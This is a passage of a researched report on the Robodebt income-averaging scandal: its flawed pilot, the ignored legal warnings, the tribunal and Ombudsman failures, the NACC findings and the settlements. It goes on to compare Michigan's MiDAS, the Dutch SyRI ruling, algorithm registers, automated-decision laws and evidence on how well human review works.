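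Ms H, another of Glenn's cases, closely resembles the invented student. She stopped working for a business in November 2010, moved away and claimed unemployment benefit. The tax data showed her working there for the entire financial year, so the system averaged her pay across that year and produced a debt of $5,874.53. She sent in bank statements and an employment contract, but a compliance officer upheld the wrong dates, which the department later admitted was an error. Her debt eventually fell to zero.

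Glenn describes the reassessments of six complainants. Two owed nothing, and the debts of the other four fell by between 79% and 88%. Because all six had complained, their cases do not show how common such errors were. The department had broader evidence from 2014, before the scheme began, when it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated manually and found that just over 95% were different. Some of the differences may have been small, so this does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing. But it was a strong reason to find out how large the differences were and whether the averaged debts were higher or lower.

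### What the pilot measured

The 2015 pilot had two stages. The first covered 1,000 of the people with debts for 2010–11, and the second covered 1,600 people in various risk categories over three years. The department wanted to know whether staff should calculate the debt before or after speaking to the person, how people responded to a new letter, and whether they accepted the tax office's figures.

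Of the cases opened, 69.6% led to a debt. These debts averaged $2,546, or about $1,770 per case opened, which was encouraging for a scheme meant to save money. Only 40% of people made contact after the first letter, and half of those went ahead with the tax office's figures.

None of these results shows whether the debts were correct. The department could have checked by obtaining payslips for a sample of people and comparing their averaged debts with debts calculated from the payslips. It told Glenn that it had never modelled how many debts were too high or too low. The share of people who accepted the figures is also a poor measure of accuracy, because someone can agree with a yearly total without agreeing that they earned it evenly. Appeals were rare, at about 2%, but by the time of the pilot report staff had decided eight of them and changed the result in seven, mostly to correct slight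 miscalculations.

The pilot gave a good indication of how often the online system would use averaging. If 60% of people did not respond and half of the rest accepted the total, the system would average the incomes of about 80%. According to the department's figures, by 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had a debt based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The pilot also seems to have come too late to inform the original decision. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) dates the cabinet committee's approval to 25 March 2015, and a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme says that a pilot began in April. Glenn, however, writes that the pilot took place before the department sought government approval. The department finished its report on the pilot in August, after staff had started on the 100,000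 cases.

The pilot also did not test the online system, since people who responded spoke to an officer. The department tried that system on about 1,000 cases from July 2016, but did not test the screens with users before the national launch. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. It could also count the same job twice if the employer's name did not match, such as when someone had written "Maccas" for McDonald's.

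Critics sometimes quoted an error rate of 20%, the share of people who received a letter and turned out to have no debt. Glenn objected that this was not an error rate, because a letter only asked for an explanation, and that the share had been similar under the manual process. This is a fair point about the letters, but it does not show that the debts of the other 80% were accurate. Many of those people were given an averaged debt that nobody had compared with a payslip.

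### Savings, letters and people

The government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from matching incomes. The plan was to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The Royal Commission's overview says this reasoning was mistaken because a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and because staff had already investigated the 20,000 or so most promising files from each year, so most of the money had probably been recovered.

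The department went from about 20,000 investigations a year to sending 20,000 letters a week. It planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, 39 times the earlier annual number of investigations.

Published totals of the people affected differ mainly because they count different groups. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), the judgment on a class action settlement, makes it possible to reconcile them:

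| Group | People (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Averaged debt, and the government recovered some or all of it | 381,000 |
| Averaged debt, but the government recovered nothing | 52,000 |
| Paid more than the debt they actually owed | 13,000 |
| Other members, whose debts came from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence | 202,000 |
| All members of the class action | 648,000 |

The first two groups add up to the usual figure of 433,000. The government claimed at least $1.763 billion from them, or about $4,070 each, and recovered about $751 million of that. The Royal Commission's figures are slightly lower, at $1.751 billion and $746 million, while a Senate committee's *Accountability and justice* gives $1.73 billion and almost $752 million. These differences may reflect counts made at different times.

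None of these figures is the total false debt. Some people had been overpaid, but by less than the debt claimed, and the government eventually cancelled averaged debts in full whether or not the person owed anything.

The scheme lost money overall. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the Royal Commission, quoted its estimate that the scheme had cost $971 million. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) puts the loss at $565 million, presumably after subtracting about $406 million that the scheme saved. Later compensation made the loss much larger. In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement of $548.5 million, and The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

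### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan made some of the same mistakes in its unemployment insurance. In 2013 the state introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which looked for claims where the worker's information did not match the employer's. A critic told Michigan Public (2015) that the system then issued fraud findings without human involvement. The state recorded over 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, more than five times the yearly average. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that MiDAS also searched claims from the previous six years.

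Some of the accusations involved a practice similar to averaging. Bridge Michigan calls it "income spreading" and says it affected people with occasional earnings until a legal settlement ended it. For example, if someone earns $2,600 in four weeks of work and the system spreads this over 13 weeks, it assigns $200 to each of the nine weeks without earnings, which makes a truthful claim for those weeks look false.

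Michigan treated such a mismatch as fraud, so the consequences were harsher than in Australia. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. On the hypothetical student's $5,200 debt, a 10% Australian penalty would be $520, while Michigan's would be $20,800 on top of the debt. Michigan also took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016) reported that a state review found Michigan's MiDAS system had been wrong in 93% of the fraud accusations examined, or at least 20,000. According to Government Technology, that rate applies to the nearly two years in which MiDAS ran without active human oversight, and the state has required a person to verify the findings since August 2015. A later review covered about 28,000 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. By May 2017, the state had reversed 47.5%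 of those it had examined that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

The state agreed to review the cases of roughly 40,000 people, a figure often mistaken for the number MiDAS wrongly accused. InsuranceNewsNet's *Michigan Dems say they'll tackle fraud scandal at unemployment agency* describes more than 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. If the two reviews covered different cases and the 47.5% held for all 28,000, the state was wrong in about 33,000 cases, or roughly two-thirds.

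### A simple rule was enough

Robodebt did this harm without machine learning. Murray and colleagues point out that its algorithm was comparatively simple, so the results were entirely predictable. Anyone with the student's payslips could have found the fault in a few minutes. Whiteford, who warned about averaging in 2017, recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that".

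A more advanced model would not have solved the problem either, because many patterns of fortnightly pay add up to $26,000 and it is impossible to tell from the yearly total which one is real. A model might have predicted which people had steady incomes, but that prediction would not be evidence of what a particular person earned in a particular fortnight.

The data match was a reasonable way to choose files for checking, and the department had used it that way for years. The false debts arose because the department began to treat a discrepancy as proof of a debt unless the person could disprove it. Human review would have helped only if the reviewers had better information than the software. Staff who averaged incomes by hand in 2015 made the same error, whereas officers under the older process could require employers to hand over payroll records.

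## Why warnings did not stop Robodebt, 2014 to 2026

Government lawyers objected to Robodebt's method in 2014, months before Cabinet approved the scheme. Over the next five years, front-line staff, tribunal members, academics and an ombudsman's investigators raised much the same problem, but the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the scheme later reconstructed who knew what. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out the commission's findings chapter by chapter.

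### Legal advice and the Cabinet submission

Two departments were involved. Human Services paid benefits and ran Robodebt, while Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy.

In June 2014 compliance staff at Human Services proposed using averaged tax-office income to calculate debts. They believed a section of the Social Security Act allowed this, but it permitted a form of averaging only in specific circumstances. The two officials who relied on the section were not lawyers. Human Services took the idea to Social Services that October. Working only from a description of the proposal, lawyers there advised that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", because the law based a person's entitlement on their income in each fortnight.

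In January 2015 a colleague gave Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, stronger advice against the proposal. Her department sent its objections to Human Services, where Mark Withnell, the general manager for business integrity, marked them "DO NOT FORWARD" and passed them to two colleagues. He then removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from a draft brief to the social services minister, Scott Morrison. The version Morrison signed on 20 February still mentioned that the law would have to change, but did not make it obvious that averaging was the reason.

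The submission that went to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee on 25 March left out both points. It included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The proposal was one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio. Ministers could read the answer to a checklist question, "Is legislation required?", as meaning that lawyers had cleared it. Ministers who didn't already know the proposal's history could not have learned from the submission that government lawyers had objected.

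Social Services could have attached its legal advice to the submission. It did not even give the advice to Human Services, because its officials usually shared legal advice only on request, for fear of losing legal privilege. The Royal Commission doubted that this fear was justified, since the privilege belonged to the Commonwealth as a whole, not to one department.

### Staff inside Human Services

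Unlike the lawyers and ministers, compliance officers could see individual files. One of them, Colleen Taylor, worried that the new process did not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy and calculate a debt. She told her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, and later her director. In January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the secretary (official head) of Human Services. The same day, Campbell emailed staff to say that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. The Royal Commission found that this was false and that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

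Some bad news never reached Campbell, at least in writing. Far fewer people responded in the 2015 pilot than the budget had assumed. Staff drafted a brief for her on the results, but an email that November recorded Withnell's advice that it would not go to her. The Royal Commission thought that either she had preferred to hear the results orally or her staff had been afraid to tell her.

Human Services itself still had no legal advice on averaging in January 2017, 18 months after the scheme began, when an official standing in for Campbell asked for some. The Royal Commission found that Campbell stopped work on the advice because she feared it would expose the scheme to the Ombudsman.

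By July 2017 the human services minister, Alan Tudge, knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor. The department had looked into one of the deaths, but mainly to check whether staff had followed procedure. Tudge did not order a full review. Earlier that year he had used recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power.

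### How the department could lose hundreds of cases and carry on

People could appeal against a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members examined the evidence in each case and made a new decision. On 8 March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, decided that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He directed Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain. A lawyer at the department reviewed his decision and found no error of law or grounds for appeal, but the department continued to average other people's incomes.

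The department could keep issuing debt notices after losing at the tribunal because a tribunal decision binds the agency only in that case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that a tribunal member "stands in the shoes" of the original official and replaces that official's decision. The new decision does not strike down the rule or the software behind the original one. Only a court could settle the law for everybody. People who won at the tribunal had little reason to go to court, and the department chose not to.

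The tribunal also did not publish these first-tier decisions. The Canberra Times reported that an appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public. Human Services did not tell other tribunal members about its losses, and some members continued to accept averaging. Human Services then used the disagreement between members to justify rejecting Carney's reasoning. In 2018 the government began one appeal, but Social Services dropped it after a legal officer pointed out that it would make the question of legality public.

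The minister Bill Shorten told parliament that the Royal Commission had counted 424 cases in which the tribunal ruled against averaging (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). If those debts were of average size, about $4,070 each, accepting every ruling cost the government roughly $1.7 million. A court ruling on the method would have put at risk all of the $1.76 billion in averaged debts it was claiming at the time. The judge who approved the first class action settlement said that the Commonwealth could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing them to a court.

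An agency can still choose its own interpretation of the law over a tribunal's. In August 2024, a tribunal decision cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated debts affected by income apportionment, another method of spreading earnings over time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that the department announced that October that it would instead review these debts using its own interpretation of the law.

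### The Ombudsman's investigation in 2017

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation on 10 January 2017 after receiving many complaints. According to its *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), the office formally asked Human Services for documents, including legal advice, and put questions to Social Services.

Social Services officials met the investigators on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. The officials then asked one of the lawyers who had written that advice to provide another opinion. She now advised that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this opinion was wrong and resulted from pressure from a colleague. On 19 February the investigators asked for any legal advice on averaging. Social Services sent the new opinion but did not include the 2014 advice.

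The investigators discovered that something was missing because Human Services had separately given them the brief that Morrison signed in 2015, which mentioned a change in the law. When they asked about it, Social Services sent both opinions on 1 March. It said that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since adjusted its plans. This was untrue, and Social Services withheld the lawyers' original instructions, which would have shown that the proposal was the same.

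The Ombudsman's office therefore had the 2014 advice about a month before it published its report. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, was still unsure whether averaging was lawful. A draft of his report raised the question, but the final version left it out. Louise Macleod, who worked on the investigation, could not persuade him to include her team's concerns, The Canberra Times reported. Glenn later told the Royal Commission that he should have referred the matter to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023).

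Glenn gave considerable weight to a letter in which the secretary of Social Services assured him that the scheme complied with legislation. The secretary had not checked this or seen the 2014 advice. Glenn published the letter as an appendix to his report, and both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme. The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good", as The Canberra Times reported. It also criticised the Ombudsman's own processes, in a passage quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was still misreading the report in 2026, when it wrote that the Ombudsman had determined in 2017 that the system complied with legislation.

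### Doubts in 2018 and court cases in 2019

Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell at Human Services, had no part in designing the scheme. In March 2018 she asked her chief counsel, Annette Musolino, about another of Carney's decisions: "Did we make an error?" Musolino replied that they had not, and later told Leon that officials were entitled to rely on the best available evidence. The Royal Commission objected that the phrase "best available evidence" has no particular legal status, and that evidence must be able to support the decision. Musolino already knew that in January 2017 her department's lawyers had found no convincing argument for averaging.

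Social Services asked an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice, and the firm sent a draft opinion on 14 August 2018. The department paid the bill but never had the opinion finalised. The Royal Commission thought the manager who commissioned it must have realised how difficult it would be for Campbell, by then the head of Social Services. The manager left without sending it to Campbell or the minister.

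In February 2019 a Ms Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The Department of Human Services recalculated the debt within days. The Royal Commission found that the department's strategy was to prevent the court from ruling on income averaging.

At that time the Ombudsman's office was preparing a follow-up report with a section on legality. Leon urged the Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, to remove the section, arguing that it might influence the court and that the legal position was "not uncertain". Manthorpe agreed on 13 March. Two weeks later the government's solicitors advised in a draft that Masterton had good prospects of winning. The report had not yet been published, but Leon did not correct what she had told Manthorpe. The Royal Commission called her statement misleading, but found no bad faith in how she handled the litigation.

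In June 2019 a second claimant, Deanna Amato, went to the Federal Court. The solicitors had recommended asking a senior barrister about the whole scheme, but Human Services took five months to prepare the request. On 24 September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that income averaging as the scheme used it did not comply with the law. The responsible minister did not see this opinion until 29 October. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer base debts solely on averaged income, and lawyers started a class action the same day. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019.

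Two court cases achieved what more than 400 tribunal decisions had not, largely before any ruling, because they forced the department to find out whether it could defend its method in public. It needed lawyers from outside the two departments to answer that question, and they told it that it probably could not defend the method.

### What the Royal Commission found

A new government set up the Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes in August 2022. The Commission had far more evidence than the Ombudsman. According to its announcement, *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, it issued 380 notices demanding information or documents, obtained over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses in 303 hours of hearings.

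In her July 2023 report, Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and wrote that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it in early 2017, when it became apparent that the scheme was probably illegal. She described dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis, and was equally critical of the bodies that should have stopped the scheme, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal.

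She also considered automation a key factor in the harm, because at the outset it removed people from the process. The system followed business rules and could not depart from them, as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* explains. Two of the 57 recommendations in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) deal directly with automated decisions:

- The government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation. People should have a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of how the process works, and agencies should make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.
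- It should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical design, fairness, bias and ease of use.

Outside experts understood the flaw in Robodebt, but the Department of Human Services ignored them. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks criticised the scheme's legal basis at a conference. Musolino emailed Campbell a summary that evening, and the department did not seek outside advice. If the business rules had been published, an expert could have spotted the income averaging immediately, but an audit body would also need some way to make an agency respond.

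Other recommendations would require budget proposals to state whether the law must change, and the new tribunal to publish important first-tier decisions. The Australian Government counted 56 recommendations and accepted all of them, fully or in principle. The Royal Commission's list has 56 numbered recommendations and one without a number. The government presumably did not count the unnumbered one, which would end the automatic confidentiality of Cabinet documents.

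### Operation Myrtleford

In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which had just begun work. In April 2024 the NACC decided to take no action. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and a former judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the decision. An investigation, Operation Myrtleford, began in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner, who heard the six and 33 other witnesses in private. The report came out on 11 March 2026.

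| Person | Position in the relevant period | Royal Commission's concern | NACC finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Human Services | Did nothing to correct a misleading Cabinet submission he helped to write | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
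| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, Human Services | Withheld proper legal advice, then overstated the case for averaging | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell | Secretary, Human Services | Helped to mislead Cabinet, and stopped legal advice and a consultants' report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services | May have known that the submission was misleading, or dishonestly failed to ask | No corrupt conduct |

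The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that it would. Unlike the Royal Commission, it was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead Cabinet. It thought colleagues might have persuaded him by late February 2015 that no new law was necessary. It also found that Wilson had left the 2014 advice out of her department's first reply to the Ombudsman and had knowingly made misleading claims in the second.

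The NACC referred neither Withnell nor Wilson for prosecution because its best evidence was their own admissions, and the law does not allow prosecutors to use what a person tells the NACC against that person. Withnell had admitted that he rewrote the proposal to make it look as if there would be no averaging, and Wilson had admitted that she probably left out the 2014 advice. The NACC decides on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. The NACC concluded that without these admissions, a reasonable doubt would remain in both cases.

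The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) cleared Morrison because it blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice the misleading advice, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) took this as a rejection of the Royal Commission's case against him. One allegation against Campbell was that she had told the consultancy PwC not to deliver a critical report on the scheme. The NACC demanded PwC's records and received eight documents, but none mentioned such an instruction.

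The welfare organisation ACOSS (2026) said the NACC's findings would be devastating for victims, and pointed out that the commission had cleared a former prime minister and a former department head. The MP Andrew Wilkie (2026) called the report a rare moment of accountability but said many would find it hard to reconcile the lack of criminal referrals with the harm.

These critics are right that the two most senior people escaped an adverse finding, partly because the NACC was looking for corruption, and a minister can fail badly without being corrupt. The Royal Commission criticised Morrison for having "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking an obvious question. If he did not ask because he trusted his officials, he neglected his duty as a minister but did not act dishonestly. A corruption inquiry is therefore more likely to make findings against officials who write false statements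 than against superiors who accept them without question.

### Settlements

The government cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging and refunded what people had paid. The first class action settlement, reached in 2020, was worth $1.8 billion, according to iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*. Nearly all of that must have been refunds and cancelled debts, since Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the payments to class members in 2022 at about $112 million. If the $112 million were shared equally among the 381,000 people who had paid something towards an averaged debt, each would get about $290.

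SBS reports that that settlement did not take account of what the Royal Commission later uncovered. The claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation. About 125,000 registered claimants will receive an average of $3,800 each, slightly less than the average debt the government had claimed. People who did not register by May 2026 will receive none of this money. The lawyers expect to pay fixed amounts between October 2026 and March 2027, but claimants who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

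### Technology, law or honesty

Technology explains the scale of Robodebt better than its persistence, because the flaw in income averaging was easy to see. The law was also clear enough that lawyers at Social Services correctly advised in 2014, from a description of the proposal, that it would be unlawful.

Officials were dishonest at two points when the truth might have stopped the scheme. If Withnell had admitted in early 2015 that averaging remained in the plan, Social Services would probably have insisted on new legislation, and the government would have had to defend the method in parliament. If Wilson had been honest in 2017, the Ombudsman would have known that the 2014 advice applied to the scheme already in use.

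But two dishonest officials cannot account for five years. The weakness of the government's legal arrangements explains more of that time than any single lie does. The Ombudsman's office eventually received the 2014 advice but still removed its doubts from the report. Lawyers at Human Services knew about the tribunal losses, and the Clayton Utz opinion was available to staff at Social Services. Most of the people involved could let the scheme continue without lying, by not asking for an answer they didn't want. Their departments were under strong pressure to find savings, and the legal arrangements made it easy not to ask, since a department could leave an opinion in draft or accept a tribunal loss without explaining why it had changed nothing.

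### What an overseer can do when the agency holds the documents

The Ombudsman's investigation shows some ways to investigate an uncooperative agency. Investigators can ask two departments for the same papers and compare the answers, which is how the Ombudsman's staff noticed the missing advice in 2017, apparently by luck. They can ask for the instructions given to a lawyer as well as the lawyer's opinion. They can also test the system themselves, as Glenn's office could have done by checking a sample of averaged debts against payslips. Dutch inspectors made similar progress by going to the tax office and looking at its screens.

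The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty on department heads and staff to help the Ombudsman, stronger powers for the Ombudsman to obtain information, and a log of all communications during an investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has implemented the recommendations on dealing with the Ombudsman. These changes should make it harder to withhold a document by accident or out of habit. They will do less to deter an official who is determined to withhold one, since it took six years and a Royal Commission to establish that Wilson had misled the Ombudsman, and she will not face prosecution.

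More access to documents would not have solved the 2019 problem either. Manthorpe's office had already written its section on legality, and he removed it because the head of the department under investigation asked him to. An ombudsman who cannot settle a legal question can still publish, without the agency's consent, that it remains open.

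## Court rulings, registers and human review after the scandals, 2020 to 2026

In February 2020, a court in The Hague struck down a system for finding welfare fraud. The system was separate from the childcare benefits scandal, on which a Dutch parliamentary inquiry reported ten months later. Governments have since set up public registers of algorithms, promised laws on automated decisions and relied on officials to review what software recommends. Agencies have been slow to comply, and some of the most important rules have not yet taken effect.

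### The SyRI judgment

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (system risk indication), let Dutch public bodies combine their records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, debts, education, pensions and benefits. The judgment, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes how a project worked:

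1. Two or more bodies, such as a city and the tax office, asked the social affairs minister to run SyRI for a particular project.
2. A separate agency linked their files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
3. Software compared the coded records with a risk model. Each indicator carried points, with more points for rarer circumstances, and a total that reached a set threshold produced a possible hit.
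4. The agency decoded the hits and sent them to a government inspectorate, where analysts removed false positives and decided who deserved investigation.
5. The minister sent a "risk report" on each of those people to the bodies that had asked for the project, and could keep it for up to two years.

Linking files can reveal contradictions that no single office would notice. The government gave the example of a person who receives social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance as part of a married couple. After SyRI got its own legal basis, the government launched five projects, all in what it regarded as problem districts. It announced each project in the official gazette but did not have to tell the people whose data it used, even if they became the subject of a risk report.

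A group of civil society organisations sued, and a trade union federation joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right only if the interference is necessary in a democratic society, which requires a fair balance between the purpose of the interference and the intrusion it causes. The court accepted the purpose, agreeing that welfare fraud was a serious problem and that the government should use new technology against it.

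The government lost because the safeguards were inadequate, and the main weakness was secrecy. It would not disclose the risk model, the indicators or the data used in a given project. There is some reason to keep indicators secret, since a fraudster who knows that a growing bank balance raises the risk score can put the money elsewhere. But nobody outside could check whether the indicators predicted fraud, and people could hardly contest a risk report they did not know about. The court itself could not tell whether the model linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. It took that risk seriously because of the amount of data and the use of risk profiles.

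The government replied that inspectors had validated the model and that analysts checked every hit. But it gave the court no way to examine the validation, and how the analysts made the final selection was also secret. No independent body assessed a project as a whole in advance. Each participant judged only whether its own data were necessary, although the intrusion came from combining all the participants' data.

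The court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants, so the judgment is final.

The SyRI ruling was narrower than a ban on risk scoring. The court said that using risk profiles did not in itself violate Article 8, and it left in force the section of the law that lets public bodies exchange data to combat fraud. It identified a risk of discrimination but did not find that SyRI had discriminated. It also did not decide whether a risk report was the kind of automated decision that EU data protection law restricts, or whether SyRI broke that law in other ways. The court refused to order disclosure of the risk models and pointed the claimants to a different procedure. A government could therefore try again with published indicators and independent review, and a court would have to weigh the balance again.

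### Public registers

The Dutch algorithm register is a public website where agencies describe the algorithms they use. It held 1,000 entries in September 2025, up from 675 at the start of the year, according to the interior ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The state secretary decided not to make registration a legal duty for the time being. Departments had promised to enter their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, and the government's audit service would examine how complete and accurate the entries were.

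The number of entries is a poor measure of completeness without a count of the algorithms the government uses. *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (October 2026), an article in the municipal trade publication Gemeente.nu, reported that entries were incomplete and that algorithms bought from vendors were a blind spot. The government's accompanying guidance on responsible use was often unknown or too complex.

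One of the missing entries belongs to Toeslagen, the office at the centre of the childcare benefits scandal. Since 2022 it has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser before the debt grows into the kind that ruined families in the scandal. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024. In May 2025 the Court of Audit warned that the office could use what parents told their advisers for other purposes, because staff who looked for abuse could read the advisers' notes. A parent who mentions a new partner to an adviser may therefore also be informing a fraud investigator. The office was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), which summarises a report in *de Volkskrant*.

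Britain made registration of algorithmic tools mandatory for central government departments on 6 February 2024. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires a public record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. Departments can leave out information they could withhold under freedom of information law.

Almost a year later, on 29 January 2025, someone asked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits, for a list of the AI tools it planned to register, its timetable, and any assessment of why it had not complied. The department said it held no timetable or assessment, and withheld the list because it intended to publish the records eventually. It published its first record 12 days after the request.

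The Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, ordered the department to release the list within 30 days. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2025), the request covered only the names of the tools, so the department did not need to finish checking the full records first. Some of the tools were already in use or close to going out to tender, and the commissioner did not consider it fair to delay for an undefined period. The department knew of no public deadline for publishing records under the standard. The requester got a result only by using freedom of information law, which is older and sets deadlines.

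### Laws still to come

The Australian government accepted the Robodebt Royal Commission's proposals for a legal framework and an audit body. HTI, a technology institute in Sydney, welcomed the decision in *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*. A public consultation followed from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing the framework in July 2026.

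On 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney announced a private member's bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), which would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review. She objected that the framework still did not exist. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* says the government has made no commitment to safeguards, which is too strong after the July announcement. But three years after the Royal Commission's report, the government had only decided who would lead the work.

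Some narrower Australian rules have moved faster. *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from OPC, the office that drafts federal legislation, says that a system that itself makes decisions under legislation needs express legal authority. But this guidance is for officials preparing new laws, and Robodebt went ahead without a new law. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must also disclose automated decisions, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026), and HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025) explains that they must put key details in their privacy policies. How much this helps will depend on how detailed those policies are. A policy stating that software compared tax records with reported income would have been true of Robodebt without revealing the averaging.

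The EU's AI Act is the most demanding of these laws. It treats many public uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that help decide who gets benefits or a job. Its requirements for these uses include risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Public bodies will then also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. Monterie (2026) reports in *AP waarschuwt* that the Dutch data protection authority has told organisations to start preparing for this assessment.

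The EU AI Act would probably not cover a system like Robodebt. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which describes Robodebt's income averaging fairly well. A government could therefore comply fully with the act and still run a harmful fixed-rule system.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dutch algorithm register | Running, with no legal duty to register |
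| British transparency standard | Mandatory for central departments since February 2024 |
| Australian duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies | Starts on 10 December 2026 |
| Australian framework for automated government decisions | In development |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Start on 2 December 2027 |

### Does human review catch errors?

Many of these rules depend on an official checking what the software produces. The AI Act, for example, requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

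Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, explains why such checks can fail. Officials may follow a computer's advice, a tendency known as automation bias, because it seems rational or infallible or because they lack the time, context or skills to question it. They may also do so to limit their own responsibility. An official who wrongly overrules a fraud warning has to explain why, while one who accepts a false warning can blame the system. The agency can in turn blame the official who approved the decision, so review can spread the blame without catching the error.

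Experiments suggest that officials are not always so deferential. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands. They compared how readily people followed the same prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert. The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and those in the third were all civil servants. None found that people deferred more to the algorithm. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them more alert to discrimination.

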